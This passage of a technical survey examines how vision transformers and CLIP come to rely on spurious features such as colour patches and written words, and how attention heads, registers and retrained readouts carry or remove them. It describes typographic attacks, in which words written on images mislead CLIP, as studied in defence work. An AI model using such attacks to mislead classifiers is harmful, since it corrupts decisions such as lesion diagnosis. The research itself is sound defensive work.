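| 5 below the rest | 0.01% | 0.001 | −3.0 |

The square covers 2% of the image in all three cases. It determines the prediction if one head attends to it strongly and has almost no effect otherwise.

A map of the CLS token's attention can mislead because it shows only the weights a<sub>h,t</sub>. A head may attend strongly to the square but copy nothing about its colour, because v<sub>h,t</sub> leaves the colour out. The CLS token may also receive information about the colour without ever attending to the square's own tokens, if an earlier layer copied that information to a token over plain skin.

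### Written words in CLIP

The most detailed studies of this route concern written words in images given to CLIP. Its image encoder and text encoder produce similar vectors for a matching image and caption. To classify a photograph, one encodes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and chooses the class c with the highest cosine similarity

cos(e, t<sub>c</sub>) = e · t<sub>c</sub> / (‖e‖ ‖t<sub>c</sub>‖)

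where e is the image vector and t<sub>c</sub> is the caption vector. The caption vectors therefore do the job of the weights w<sub>c</sub> in an ordinary readout.

CLIP also learns to read text in images, so writing "goose" on a photograph of a cat moves the image vector towards the caption for a goose, often far enough to change the predicted class. This is called a typographic attack, and the studies below analyse its mechanism in order to defend against it. Words are convenient for tracing because the experimenter chooses where they appear and what they mean, so they can be unrelated to the object.

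Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, wrote an incorrect class name at a random place on each image of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained two linear probes on the CLS token at every layer of several CLIP models, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. The object probe improved gradually with depth. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model.

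Part of this delay may be specific to words. To identify one of 100 words, a model has to combine strokes from several patches, so it may take several layers before the patch tokens encode a word that can be copied into the CLS token. A coloured square doesn't need to be combined across patches, so it could enter the CLS token earlier.

Hufe and colleagues also compared the probes' accuracy before and after each step within a layer. Attention steps consistently raised it for both probes, while MLP steps tended to lower it. In ViT-B, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the CLS token's variance mostly followed the same pattern, although two late MLP steps raised it and the attention step at layer 11 lowered it sharply. The researchers suggest that the MLPs compress or discard information. Any such loss could be temporary, because the next attention step can copy the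 word from the patch tokens again.

### Finding and removing the heads that read

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text. For each head, they measured how much of the CLS token's attention to patches fell on the text:

T<sub>h</sub> = Σ<sub>t in text</sub> a<sub>h,t</sub> / Σ<sub>t in patches</sub> a<sub>h,t</sub>

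In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise only after the layers containing these heads.

This score would be high even for a head that always attends to the bottom of the image, because the words were always there. It also leaves out the attention that the CLS token gives to itself, so a head that puts 2% of its attention on patches, all of it on text, gets the maximum score while copying very little.

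The highest-scoring head in ViT-B appears to use the CLS token's attention to itself as a control. When an image contains text, the head puts more total attention on the patches. Otherwise, it leaves more on the CLS token. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs also drew a lot of its attention to the patches. Hufe and colleagues inspected these and found incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. The head therefore responds to spurious text that occurs in real datasets, as well as to words that experimenters add.

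High attention doesn't prove that a head affects the answer, so Hufe and colleagues went down the ranking and removed heads one at a time. They kept a removal only if it improved accuracy on images with added words. They stopped when the next removal would have lowered accuracy on clean images by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the CLS token to zero and left its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged.

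The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100. For comparison, Hufe and colleagues ran the unmodified models on images in which text-detection software had found and blurred the words.

| Model | Heads removed | Words added, original model | Words added, heads removed | Words added, then blurred | Clean images, original model | Clean images, heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
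| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Removing at most 10.1% of a model's attention heads raised accuracy on images with words by up to 22.06 percentage points, and every model lost less than one point on clean images. The removal recovered 92% of the accuracy that blurring recovers in ViT-B but only 67% in ViT-G, so much of the text's influence in ViT-G must take other routes. It might pass through heads that the search left in place, or through patch tokens that pick up the text from their neighbours.

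The removal also lowered the models' accuracy on a word-recognition benchmark by 8 to 30 points, as expected if these heads carry text in general and not just the class names in the experiment.

The method also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for classifying photographs of skin lesions. On one melanoma dataset, adding text to the images lowered the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%. Hufe and colleagues had chosen these heads using ISIC images with and without added text.

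Instead of removing the heads, one can also vary how much they read. Hufe and colleagues set each selected head's attention from the CLS token to itself to a value α, and rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total remained 1:

a′<sub>CLS</sub> = α, a′<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α) a<sub>t</sub> / Σ<sub>patches</sub> a<sub>t</sub>

The ratios between patches stay the same, so α changes the head's total attention to the patches but not how that attention is divided among them. As α rose from 0 to 1, the written word influenced the prediction less and less. One figure caption in the paper reverses the effect of α, but by the equation and the main text, a larger α means less attention to patches. This graded effect on the prediction is good evidence that the text reaches the CLS token through these heads' attention to patches.

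### What later studies of these heads add

Ranking heads by attention alone ignores what they copy. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, combine the two. They choose a direction u in the space of a head's output and compute V<sub>t</sub> = v<sub>t</sub> · u, the strength of that direction in what the head would copy from token t. The total reaching the CLS token is F = Σ<sub>t</sub> a<sub>t</sub>V<sub>t</sub>, and raising the match score of token t changes this total at the rate

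∂F/∂s<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> (V<sub>t</sub> − F)

If F is 3, a token with weight 0.3 and V<sub>t</sub> = 8 gets a value of 1.5. A token with the same weight and V<sub>t</sub> = 3 gets zero, because attending to it more would not strengthen the direction. Each head's score is the share of the positive values that falls on text patches, averaged over many random directions.

Liu and colleagues applied this score to the last 20% of layers in five CLIP models. They tested the models on RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with misleading words. Setting α to 1 in the selected heads raised average accuracy from about 55% to 71.7%, compared with 68.5% for the heads that Hufe and colleagues selected. In ViT-H, a strict threshold that selected only four heads raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%, while fifteen heads raised it to 76.3%. Four heads therefore account for more than half of the gain, and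 the rest is spread across the other eleven.

The head with the highest text score in ViT-B is in layer 6, well outside the layers that Liu and colleagues searched. The heads they selected still worked as well on this model as those selected by Hufe and colleagues (68.7% against 68.3%). Blocking only late heads is therefore enough to get most of the benefit in ViT-B, even if the layer-6 head also contributes.

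In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, the same group (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model similar to a sparse autoencoder on the attention outputs, with a separate set of features for each head. For each feature, they computed the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate it most. The images that activate a duck feature are similar, but those that activate a text feature include book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little else in common. Heads whose features score low on this measure are therefore candidates for reading text, and finding them requires no labels or added words.

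As a control in this dictionary study, Liu and colleagues also suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each of the five models, with each set the same size as the selected one. Averaged over the draws, accuracy on images with added words changed by −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, while suppressing the selected heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Suppressing random sets also hurt performance on clean images far more. But in the largest model, the best random set raised accuracy on images with added words by 12.6 points, almost as much as the selected set's 12.8. Without such a control, a gain from one hand-picked set of heads would therefore be weak evidence.

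The heads respond to the look of writing, whether or not it can be read. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads by attribution score barely changed in ViT-B (a rank correlation of 0.978) and stayed similar in ViT-H (0.794). In ViT-B, a ranking made with a plain border instead of text predicted the heads' effects about as well, so some of these heads seem to attend to borders in general. Borders and textures were much less informative in ViT-H. In a small model, a coloured patch at the edge of a lesion photograph might therefore pass through some of the same heads as text, but nobody has tested this.

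The rankings only roughly match the measured effect of suppressing each head alone, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.71 for the new scores. A simpler gradient score, which needs no learned features, did about as well as the attribution score. Suppressing heads selected by image similarity lowered accuracy on clean images by one point on average, but by about three in the largest model. Suppressing a head only when its contribution to the CLS token was larger than is usual for a text-free image reduced that model's drop to 0.4 points.

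The evidence is much weaker for models that answer questions about images. These often pass all the patch tokens to a language model and may have no CLS token, so protecting the summary token isn't enough. When Liu and colleagues removed the outputs of the selected heads, accuracy on images with misleading text improved by about 1 to 2 points in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 and hardly at all in InternVL3.5. In the dictionary study's comparison with random heads, the choice mattered mainly for the hardest questions.

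### When a patch token stops describing its patch

Measuring attention to the text's own patches makes sense only if the tokens at those patches still hold the text's information. Early evidence suggested that patch tokens mostly keep describing their own patches, at least in models with a CLS token. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues compared transformers trained with a CLS token to ones that average the patch tokens before classification. Patch tokens in the last layer still corresponded clearly to their own positions in the models with a CLS token, but less so in those with average pooling, presumably because averaging pushes every patch token during training to help predict the class directly.

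Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described an exception in DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, and in several other models. A small number of patch tokens in these models have vectors much longer than the rest. These *high-norm tokens* make up about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens and tend to lie over plain background. According to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026), which summarises this work, the tokens lose their local content because the model reuses them to store information about the whole image. The global features that Ro and colleagues found on a few unusually large tokens in CLIP fit this description.

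To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added *registers*, learned tokens that belong to no patch and give the model another place to store such information. Registers make the maps of patch tokens smoother, but anyone tracing a feature has to check them too. Information about the coloured square could go from its patch to a register and then to the CLS token, and a search restricted to patch tokens would miss that step.

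Marouani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the CLS token and the patch tokens before and after each operation in DINOv2. Attention made the two more similar, as expected when tokens exchange information. The normalisation just before attention reduced the similarity to around zero or below, even though it applies the same learned weights to both kinds of token.

Normalisation can make the CLS token less similar to the patch tokens because it rescales each dimension separately. Take a CLS token (5, 1) and a patch token (5, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.92. If the learned weights shrink the first dimension to a tenth, the vectors become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and their similarity falls to −0.6. Real normalisation also standardises each vector, but the principle is the same. In the trained models, some dimensions had large values only in the CLS token or only in the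 patches, which made the two types of token easy to separate.

Marouani and colleagues tested whether sharing weights limits the model by training versions of DINOv2 with separate weights for the CLS token and the patch tokens. They separated the normalisation weights in every layer and, in the first third of the layers, also separated the weights that prepare tokens for attention. The average segmentation score rose from 64.5 to 66.6, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (85.4% and 85.2%). The patch tokens therefore carried more usable local detail when they did not share these weights with the CLS token. Separating the weights in the second half of the network instead did not help.

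In a design called CaiT, the CLS token joins only after the patch layers and collects its information in two final layers. A CaiT model reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.3% for the standard design. When both models had a mechanism that prevents high-norm tokens, CaiT reached 85.2% and the standard design 85.4%. Most of the information a CLS token needs can therefore reach it in two layers, which would leave far fewer heads to search when tracing a feature.

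### Does the background store the whole image?

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high-norm tokens are a symptom of a broader behavior they call lazy aggregation, in which a transformer spreads information about the object into the many background tokens and uses these to represent the whole image. They attribute this behavior to image-level labels, which don't indicate which patches matter, and to attention, which lets any token draw on any other.

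To measure it, they computed the cosine similarity between each patch token and the CLS token, then checked whether the most similar patch was inside a box around the object. For ResNets, they compared each position with the averaged vector instead. The table shows the percentage of images in which the most similar patch was inside the box.

| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Vision transformer with registers |
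|---|---|---|---|
| With class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| DINO, without labels | 71.1% | 45.3% | not reported |
| CLIP | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not raise these percentages. The DINO transformer has no high-norm tokens, yet its percentage is still far below the ResNet's. High-norm tokens therefore can't be the whole reason that background tokens resemble the CLS token.

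Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input images of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They could mask up to 70% of the patches without reducing accuracy if they started with those most similar to the CLS token. When they started with the least similar patches, masking 70% reduced accuracy by up to 60 points. The background tokens thus resemble the CLS token even though the model can classify the images without the pixels beneath them. This supports the view that information about the object has moved into the background tokens.

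The masking result fits a model that uses background positions as storage much better than one that has learned a spurious feature. Shi and colleagues call the behaviour a shortcut and partly explain it by background tokens that correlate with the label, but if the model relied on the background's appearance as evidence for the class, masking it should have reduced accuracy. The two kinds of model are easy to confuse because both respond strongly over the background.

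The similarity score doesn't show the direction of transfer either. A background token may resemble the CLS token because information moved from it to the CLS token, from the CLS token to it, or from the object to both. Marouani and colleagues' measurements show that normalisation can also reverse such similarities just before attention, so the CLS token may not attend to a patch that resembles it at the output.

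Tests give some support to the two proposed causes. Enlarging the patches to 28 by 28 pixels lowered the proportion of background tokens by about 10% and raised the share of images with the most similar patch inside the box from 44% to 52%. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer raised that share from 50.1% to 59.8%. Accuracy fell from 62% to 55% in the first experiment and from 72.3% to 63.9% in the second, so the models also differed in how well they had learned the task.

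A third change avoids this problem. Shi and colleagues replaced the summary with an average that includes, for each channel, only the patches whose values change least when the patch's vector is smoothed across channels. They expected these to be mostly object patches. In a CLIP model trained this way, averaging the 98 selected patches out of 196 gave an ImageNet accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 55.3% for averaging all of them, and a segmentation score on one benchmark of 75.9, compared with 13.5. The choice of patches therefore had little effect on classification accuracy but a very large effect on how well the patch tokens described their own patches.

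In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on layer 8 of DINOv2's smallest version, separately for high-norm tokens and for the registers of a model that has them. Features from the registers mostly matched objects and other high-level concepts, while those from high-norm tokens mostly matched texture and background. Varma and colleagues suggest that high-norm tokens collect textures and keep them away from the rest of the computation, which conflicts with the idea that these tokens store a summary of the image.

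The labels are a weak point because Varma and colleagues got them by having a language model caption the image patches on which each feature was most active. If a high-norm token no longer represents its own patch, a caption of that patch doesn't describe what the token contains. High-norm tokens lie over plain background, so the captions would mention background and texture whether or not the tokens still represent their patches. As a check, the researchers also mapped the activations into CLIP's space and found a similar grouping, but they report the agreement only qualitatively.

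They also measured how much the model's later patch representations changed when they removed features. Removing the five most active register features reduced the cosine similarity to the original by 48.17%, against 0.31% for the high-norm tokens. But removing the five least active register features reduced it by 47.05%, so the effect hardly depended on which features they removed. Replacing one of the four registers with its average value made almost no difference, and replacing two roughly halved the similarity. This suggests that the model needs working registers, but it is weak evidence about which concepts they store. The small effect for high-norm tokens counts against the idea that they hold a summary the model depends on, at least at this layer of this small model.

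The disagreement also affects how to interpret a probe on a background token. In Waterbirds, a probe that predicts the type of bird from a token over water might have learned that water goes with waterbirds, or it might use information about the bird that attention copied into the token. If the probe still predicts the type correctly when different birds are pasted onto the same background, the information came from the bird.

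## How can one show that the classifier uses the feature it contains?

The readout is the easiest place to check, because it is linear and anyone with the model can inspect its weights. Suppose adding the coloured square shifts a two-channel embedding by δ = (2, 1), and the difference between the weight vectors, w<sub>benign</sub> − w<sub>malignant</sub>, is (1, −2). The margin by which "benign" beats "malignant" then changes by

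(w<sub>benign</sub> − w<sub>malignant</sub>) · δ = 1 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 0

A probe could detect the square from either channel, but the classifier makes the same decision with or without the square. If the weight difference were (1, 2), the square would add 4 points to the margin for "benign".

In the first case, both channels respond to the square and affect the decision, but the square has no net effect because its contributions cancel. If the second channel were set to zero, the square would add 2 points to "benign". Testing channels one at a time can therefore suggest that a classifier uses a feature when that feature has no effect on the intact classifier's decision.

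In a real model, δ varies between photographs, so one should compute the change in margin for many image pairs and examine both its mean and its spread. For a vision transformer, one has to measure δ after the final normalisation, because the weights act on the normalised CLS token. Counting changed predictions is also useful, because a shift of 0.5 points towards "benign" changes the prediction only for images where "malignant" led by less than 0.5.

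A classifier is more likely to use a feature when there are many classes. In ResNet-50, the weight vectors for 1,000 classes generally have 999 independent differences, which leaves 1,049 independent directions that don't affect any comparison between classes. With two classes, there would be 2,047 such directions.

### Ranking channels by their contribution

An early study used the readout weights to search for spurious features in ImageNet classifiers. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, defined the importance of channel j for class c as

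importance = ē<sub>j</sub> × w<sub>c,j</sub>

where ē<sub>j</sub> is the channel's average value over the training images that the model assigns to class c. A channel with an average of 0.8 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.4 points to the class score.

They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, because the channels of such networks are easier to interpret. For each of 232 classes, they showed crowdworkers images and heatmaps for the five most important channels. The workers judged that 160 of the 1,160 channels responded to the background or a separate object. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one such channel, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt" all five were of this kind.

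This measure of importance ignores the other classes. A channel with a weight of 0.5 for every class would look important for all of them without changing any prediction. Singla and Feizi therefore also intervened on the images. For each channel, they took the 65 images of the class that activated it most and added noise to the region where it was active. They did not black the region out because ordinary models have never been trained on images with blacked-out regions, so accuracy could drop just because the image was unlike the training images.

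An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, reduced it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. A class can meet this criterion through its most damaging spurious region and its least damaging core region alone, so the result doesn't show that the model relies mainly on spurious features in all 34. The drake result is stronger because it holds for every region tested.

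### Copying activations between paired images

Noise on the image shows that a region matters but not which activations carry its effect. *Activation patching* tests this by copying selected activations from one run of the model into another. With a pair of lesion photographs, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the image with the square and store its activations. Suppose the margin for "benign" is 3.0.
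2. Run the image without the square. Suppose the margin is 1.0.
3. Run the image without the square again, but replace the chosen activations with the stored ones and let the later layers compute the rest. Suppose the margin is now 2.6.

The copied activations restore

(2.6 − 1.0) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.8

or 80% of the square's effect. If the first two margins are almost equal, this ratio becomes very unstable. It is then better to average the numerators and denominators over many pairs before dividing.

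Copying a complete layer always restores 100%, even if the square takes up only one of its 49 positions, because everything after the layer depends only on that layer. The method is informative only when one copies just part of a layer, such as a few positions, some of the channels, or the output of one attention head.

The next table gives invented results for ViT-B/16, to show how the activations that carry the square's effect can change with depth.

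| Activations copied after | The square's four patch tokens | All other patch tokens | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Layer 5 | 70% | 16% | 9% |
| Layer 8 | 24% | 18% | 52% |
| Layer 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In this example, the share of the effect that the CLS token carries rises from 9% after layer 5 to 52% after layer 8. The rows don't have to add up to 100%, because later layers can combine the tokens in nonlinear ways. The last row would be the same for any model whose classification layer takes only the CLS token as input, even if a probe could still detect the square perfectly in its four patch tokens.

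In ResNet-50, patching at the last feature map gives an exact breakdown by cell, since only averaging and a linear readout remain. Cell p accounts for

(w<sub>benign</sub> − w<sub>malignant</sub>) · (h<sub>p</sub><sup>with</sup> − h<sub>p</sub><sup>without</sup>) / 49

points of the change, and these amounts add up to the whole change. If the square raises the margin by 2.0 points and its own cell accounts for 1.2, then 60% of the effect passes through that cell and 40% through cells to which the convolutions have spread it.

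Copying the chosen activations in the opposite direction, from the run without the square into the run with it, tests whether the effect depends on them. The original direction tests whether they are enough to produce the effect. The results of the two tests can differ greatly.

### Redundant routes and unnatural activations

Suppose two attention heads both copy the square's colour into the CLS token, and a later layer responds fully if either does. Copying one head's output into the run without the square produces the full effect. But in the run with the square, replacing one head's output doesn't reduce the effect, because the other head still copies the colour. Someone who removes heads one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters.

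The remedy is to remove heads in groups, but ViT-B/16 has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and many more larger groups. The search for text-reading heads in CLIP avoided testing every group by removing heads cumulatively, in order of their attention to text. This is practical but can miss a pair of heads that matter only together.

Removing activations can also put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose a channel's value normally lies between 4 and 6, and the square raises it by 0.5. Setting the channel to zero lowers it by about 5, ten times the square's effect. If accuracy then drops sharply, the square may have nothing to do with it. Replacing the channel's value with its average is safer, and copying the value from the paired image is better still, because the change is then exactly the one the square causes.

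Even activations copied from another image can form an unusual combination, such as a CLS token that encodes the square among patch tokens that don't. This problem is usually small if the two images differ only in the square, but it would be much larger if the activations came from an unrelated photograph.

### Retraining only the readout

Another way to test the readout is to replace it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network as usual, freeze everything up to the embedding, and fit a new classification layer on held-out images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. They call this *deep feature reweighting*. If worst-group accuracy recovers, the embedding already contained enough information about the core feature, and the old weights made poor use of it.

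Balanced datasets usually have few images compared with the number of channels, so the method adds the penalty λ Σ<sub>j</sub> |w<sub>j</sub>|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. It also averages the weights from ten fits on different balanced subsets. Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused the training images instead of held-out ones, probably because the network had already fitted the training images, including those with mismatched backgrounds.

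With ResNet-50, the new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by about four points on both datasets. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

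Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that the original readout could use the core feature when the background was removed. They trained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird type and background, then tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Birds on matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
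|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks' ability to recognise the birds hardly depended on the correlation. But the networks started from ImageNet weights, so some of this ability probably predates their training on Waterbirds.

The scores for a complete image were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The background therefore adds roughly the same amount whatever the bird, and it changes the prediction when the bird favours the other class by less than this amount. For example, a land background that adds 2 points to "landbird" would change the prediction for a bird that favours "waterbird" by 1 point, but not for one that favours it by 3.

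A new readout can't always recover the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet from scratch on stacked pictures like those in the study by Murali and colleagues. The upper picture was a 0 or a 1 and matched the label perfectly in training, while the lower picture carried the core feature. Worst-group accuracy was 0% in every version. A new readout could still tell the lower pictures apart with high accuracy when they were handwritten 7s and 9s, or coats and dresses, but not when they were cars and trucks.

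The control was a network trained on the upper digits alone, with a new readout then fitted for the lower pictures. The readout reached 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. Of the networks trained with a perfect correlation, only the one for digits clearly beat its control, with 99%. The success with coats and dresses may therefore reflect general-purpose features learned from the upper digits, rather than anything the network learned about clothes. When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, all three networks beat their controls.

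Retraining the readout reduced reliance on texture much less than reliance on backgrounds. On images whose shape matches one class and whose texture matches another, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. So most of the change required different features, not just different weights on the existing ones.

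### Which neurons respond to the colour patch?

High worst-group accuracy after retraining doesn't show that the classifier has stopped using the spurious feature. To look into this, Le and colleagues devised a *neuron spurious score* in their 2025 study of ISIC and Waterbirds. A neuron here is one channel of the embedding. For each of N images, they compute a heatmap of the regions that activate neuron i, keep only the part above a threshold, and measure how much of it lies inside the spurious region:

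s<sub>i</sub> = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> [Σ(b<sub>ij</sub> ⊙ m<sub>j</sub>) / Σb<sub>ij</sub>]

Here b<sub>ij</sub> is the thresholded heatmap for image j, m<sub>j</sub> is the mask of the spurious region, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. If 7 of every 10 highlighted pixels lie on the colour patch, the neuron's score is 0.7.

The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a feature map by its gradient, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. In a ResNet, each neuron is the average of one channel, so Grad-CAM applied to the last feature map returns that channel's own map, on a grid as coarse as 7 by 7. Le and colleagues show a neuron with a low score even though its heatmap seems to follow the edge of the patch. The score also leaves out the readout weights, so a neuron can score high without affecting the prediction.

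On ISIC, the neurons of ResNet-18 had average scores between 0 and 0.8 over 50 training images. Neurons near the top of the range consistently highlighted the patch, and those near the bottom highlighted the lesion. Those in between highlighted one or the other, depending on the image. Le and colleagues then set the readout weights of all neurons scoring above 0.7 to zero. They also fine-tuned the readout on balanced images, with and without these neurons.

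| Change to ResNet-18 | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| High-scoring neurons removed | 90% | 100% | 59% | 40% |
| Readout fine-tuned | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Both | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Removing the neurons that respond most clearly to the patch raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Fine-tuning the readout raised it much more, but also raised accuracy on malignant images without a patch by 18 points and lowered accuracy on benign images without one by 11. The new readout therefore classifies more images as malignant in general. The accuracy gap between malignant images with and without a patch grew from 20 points to 24. Accuracy gaps are a rough measure because they depend on how many images lie close to the decision boundary, but this one provides no evidence that fine-tuning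 reduced the effect of the patch.

Deep feature reweighting raised worst-group accuracy further, to 71%, and set 80% of the readout weights to zero. The neurons it kept had an average spurious score of 0.39, compared with 0.40 before. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 46% to 82%, while the average score fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. Le and colleagues conclude that the method changes how neurons work together but doesn't eliminate what the network has learned about the spurious feature.

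This is correct for the embedding, which the method leaves unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the new classifier still uses the patch. In the example with δ = (2, 1), both channels respond to the square, so both could have high spurious scores, yet the square doesn't affect the readout's output. To find out, one would have to compare the change in margin on paired images before and after retraining.

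Le and colleagues also tested PruSC, a method that freezes the trained weights and learns which ones to remove throughout the network. It removed 48% of the whole model and 65% of the last layer. Worst-group accuracy reached 73%, about the same as with deep feature reweighting, but the average spurious score fell to 0.18. Two models can therefore have similar worst-group accuracy even when their neurons respond very differently to the patch.

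*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, examined individual neurons that the new readout keeps. Some focused on the lesion in images without a patch, but on the patch when there was one. A linear readout can't keep such a neuron's response to the lesion without also keeping its response to the patch, though it may be able to offset the patch response with other neurons. The paper shows selected examples and doesn't measure how common these neurons are.

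Its accuracy figures for ResNet-50 suggest a further problem. After reweighting, the model correctly classified 99% of malignant images with a patch and 86% of those without one. For benign images, the figures were 96% with a patch and 78% without. A patch thus made the correct answer more likely in both classes, which a simple link between patches and "benign" can't explain. The patches on benign images were real, but those on malignant images were artificial, including in the balanced set used for retraining. The new readout may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would make the 99% figure misleading.

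### Removing the patch from the whole network

In another experiment, Le and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the parts of ResNet-18 that process the patch. They froze the trained weights and learned a mask that selects which weights to keep, using training data with one group left out. The mask should drop weights needed only for that group.

| Group left out | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
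|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no mask | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
| Benign with patch | 93% | 93% | 49% | 45% |
| Benign without patch | 18% | 99% | 87% | 62% |

Leaving out the benign images with a patch nearly removed the patch's effect, cutting the gap between the two malignant groups from 20 points to 4. (The paper's text gives 99% for both benign groups in this row, but the figure shows 93%.) However, accuracy on malignant images without a patch also fell, from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues infer that the weights that encode the patch also carry information needed to recognise malignant lesions. This is plausible, but malignant lesions are hard for this network to classify, and any pruning might lower its accuracy on them. Removing the same number of weights at random would test this.

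Leaving out the benign images without a patch reduced accuracy on that group to 18%, which Le and colleagues take as evidence of a separate component for benign lesions. A simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that every benign image in the remaining data has a patch and no malignant image does, so learning the mask rewards the rule that an image without a patch is malignant. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and it can strengthen a shortcut as well as expose one. The masked network can't be relying on this rule alone, since it still recognised 62% of malignant images with a patch.

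Accuracy on benign images with a patch stayed above 90% in both experiments. Le and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the network can recognise these images from either the patch or the lesion. Accuracy on this group would therefore be a poor test of whether a network has stopped using the patch.

The separation was weaker in ViT-B/16. Its neurons averaged a spurious score of 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, and Le and colleagues found no clear set that responded only to the spurious feature. They suggest that attention spreads each neuron's focus over the whole image. But the score of an evenly spread heatmap would be about equal to the share of the image that the spurious region covers, and in Waterbirds the background usually covers far more than 14%. Some of the low scores may instead come from empty heatmaps, which count as zero, or from Grad-CAM working poorly on transformers.

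Deep feature reweighting was just as effective in ViT-B/16, raising worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76% on ISIC and from 66% to 86% on Waterbirds. In one ISIC example, four of the twelve attention heads in layer 9 strongly linked a patch token on the lesion to the colour patch. This suggests the model mixes the two features before the end of the network, but attention weights alone don't show that the mixing affects the prediction.

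### Should the readout use earlier layers too?

If a network discards part of the core feature before the embedding, a new readout trained on the embedding cannot recover it, but a readout that also uses earlier layers might. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) tested this idea with ResNet-50 in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They joined the features of all layers into one vector and fitted a linear classifier on balanced images, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unhelpful feature towards zero together. They then trained a new readout on only the features with the largest weights.

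The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs. HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images.

| Dataset | Embedding only | Features from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gain on CelebA is clearly larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of less than one point. On HAM10000 the standard deviations were about 2 to 3 points, so the gain there could be chance. On Waterbirds the extra layers made the result worse. Hameed and colleagues point out that Waterbirds is an easier dataset, where a new readout on a network trained only on ImageNet already reaches about 88%. The earlier layers may have had little left to add, while the longer vector gave the classifier more ways to overfit a small balanced set.

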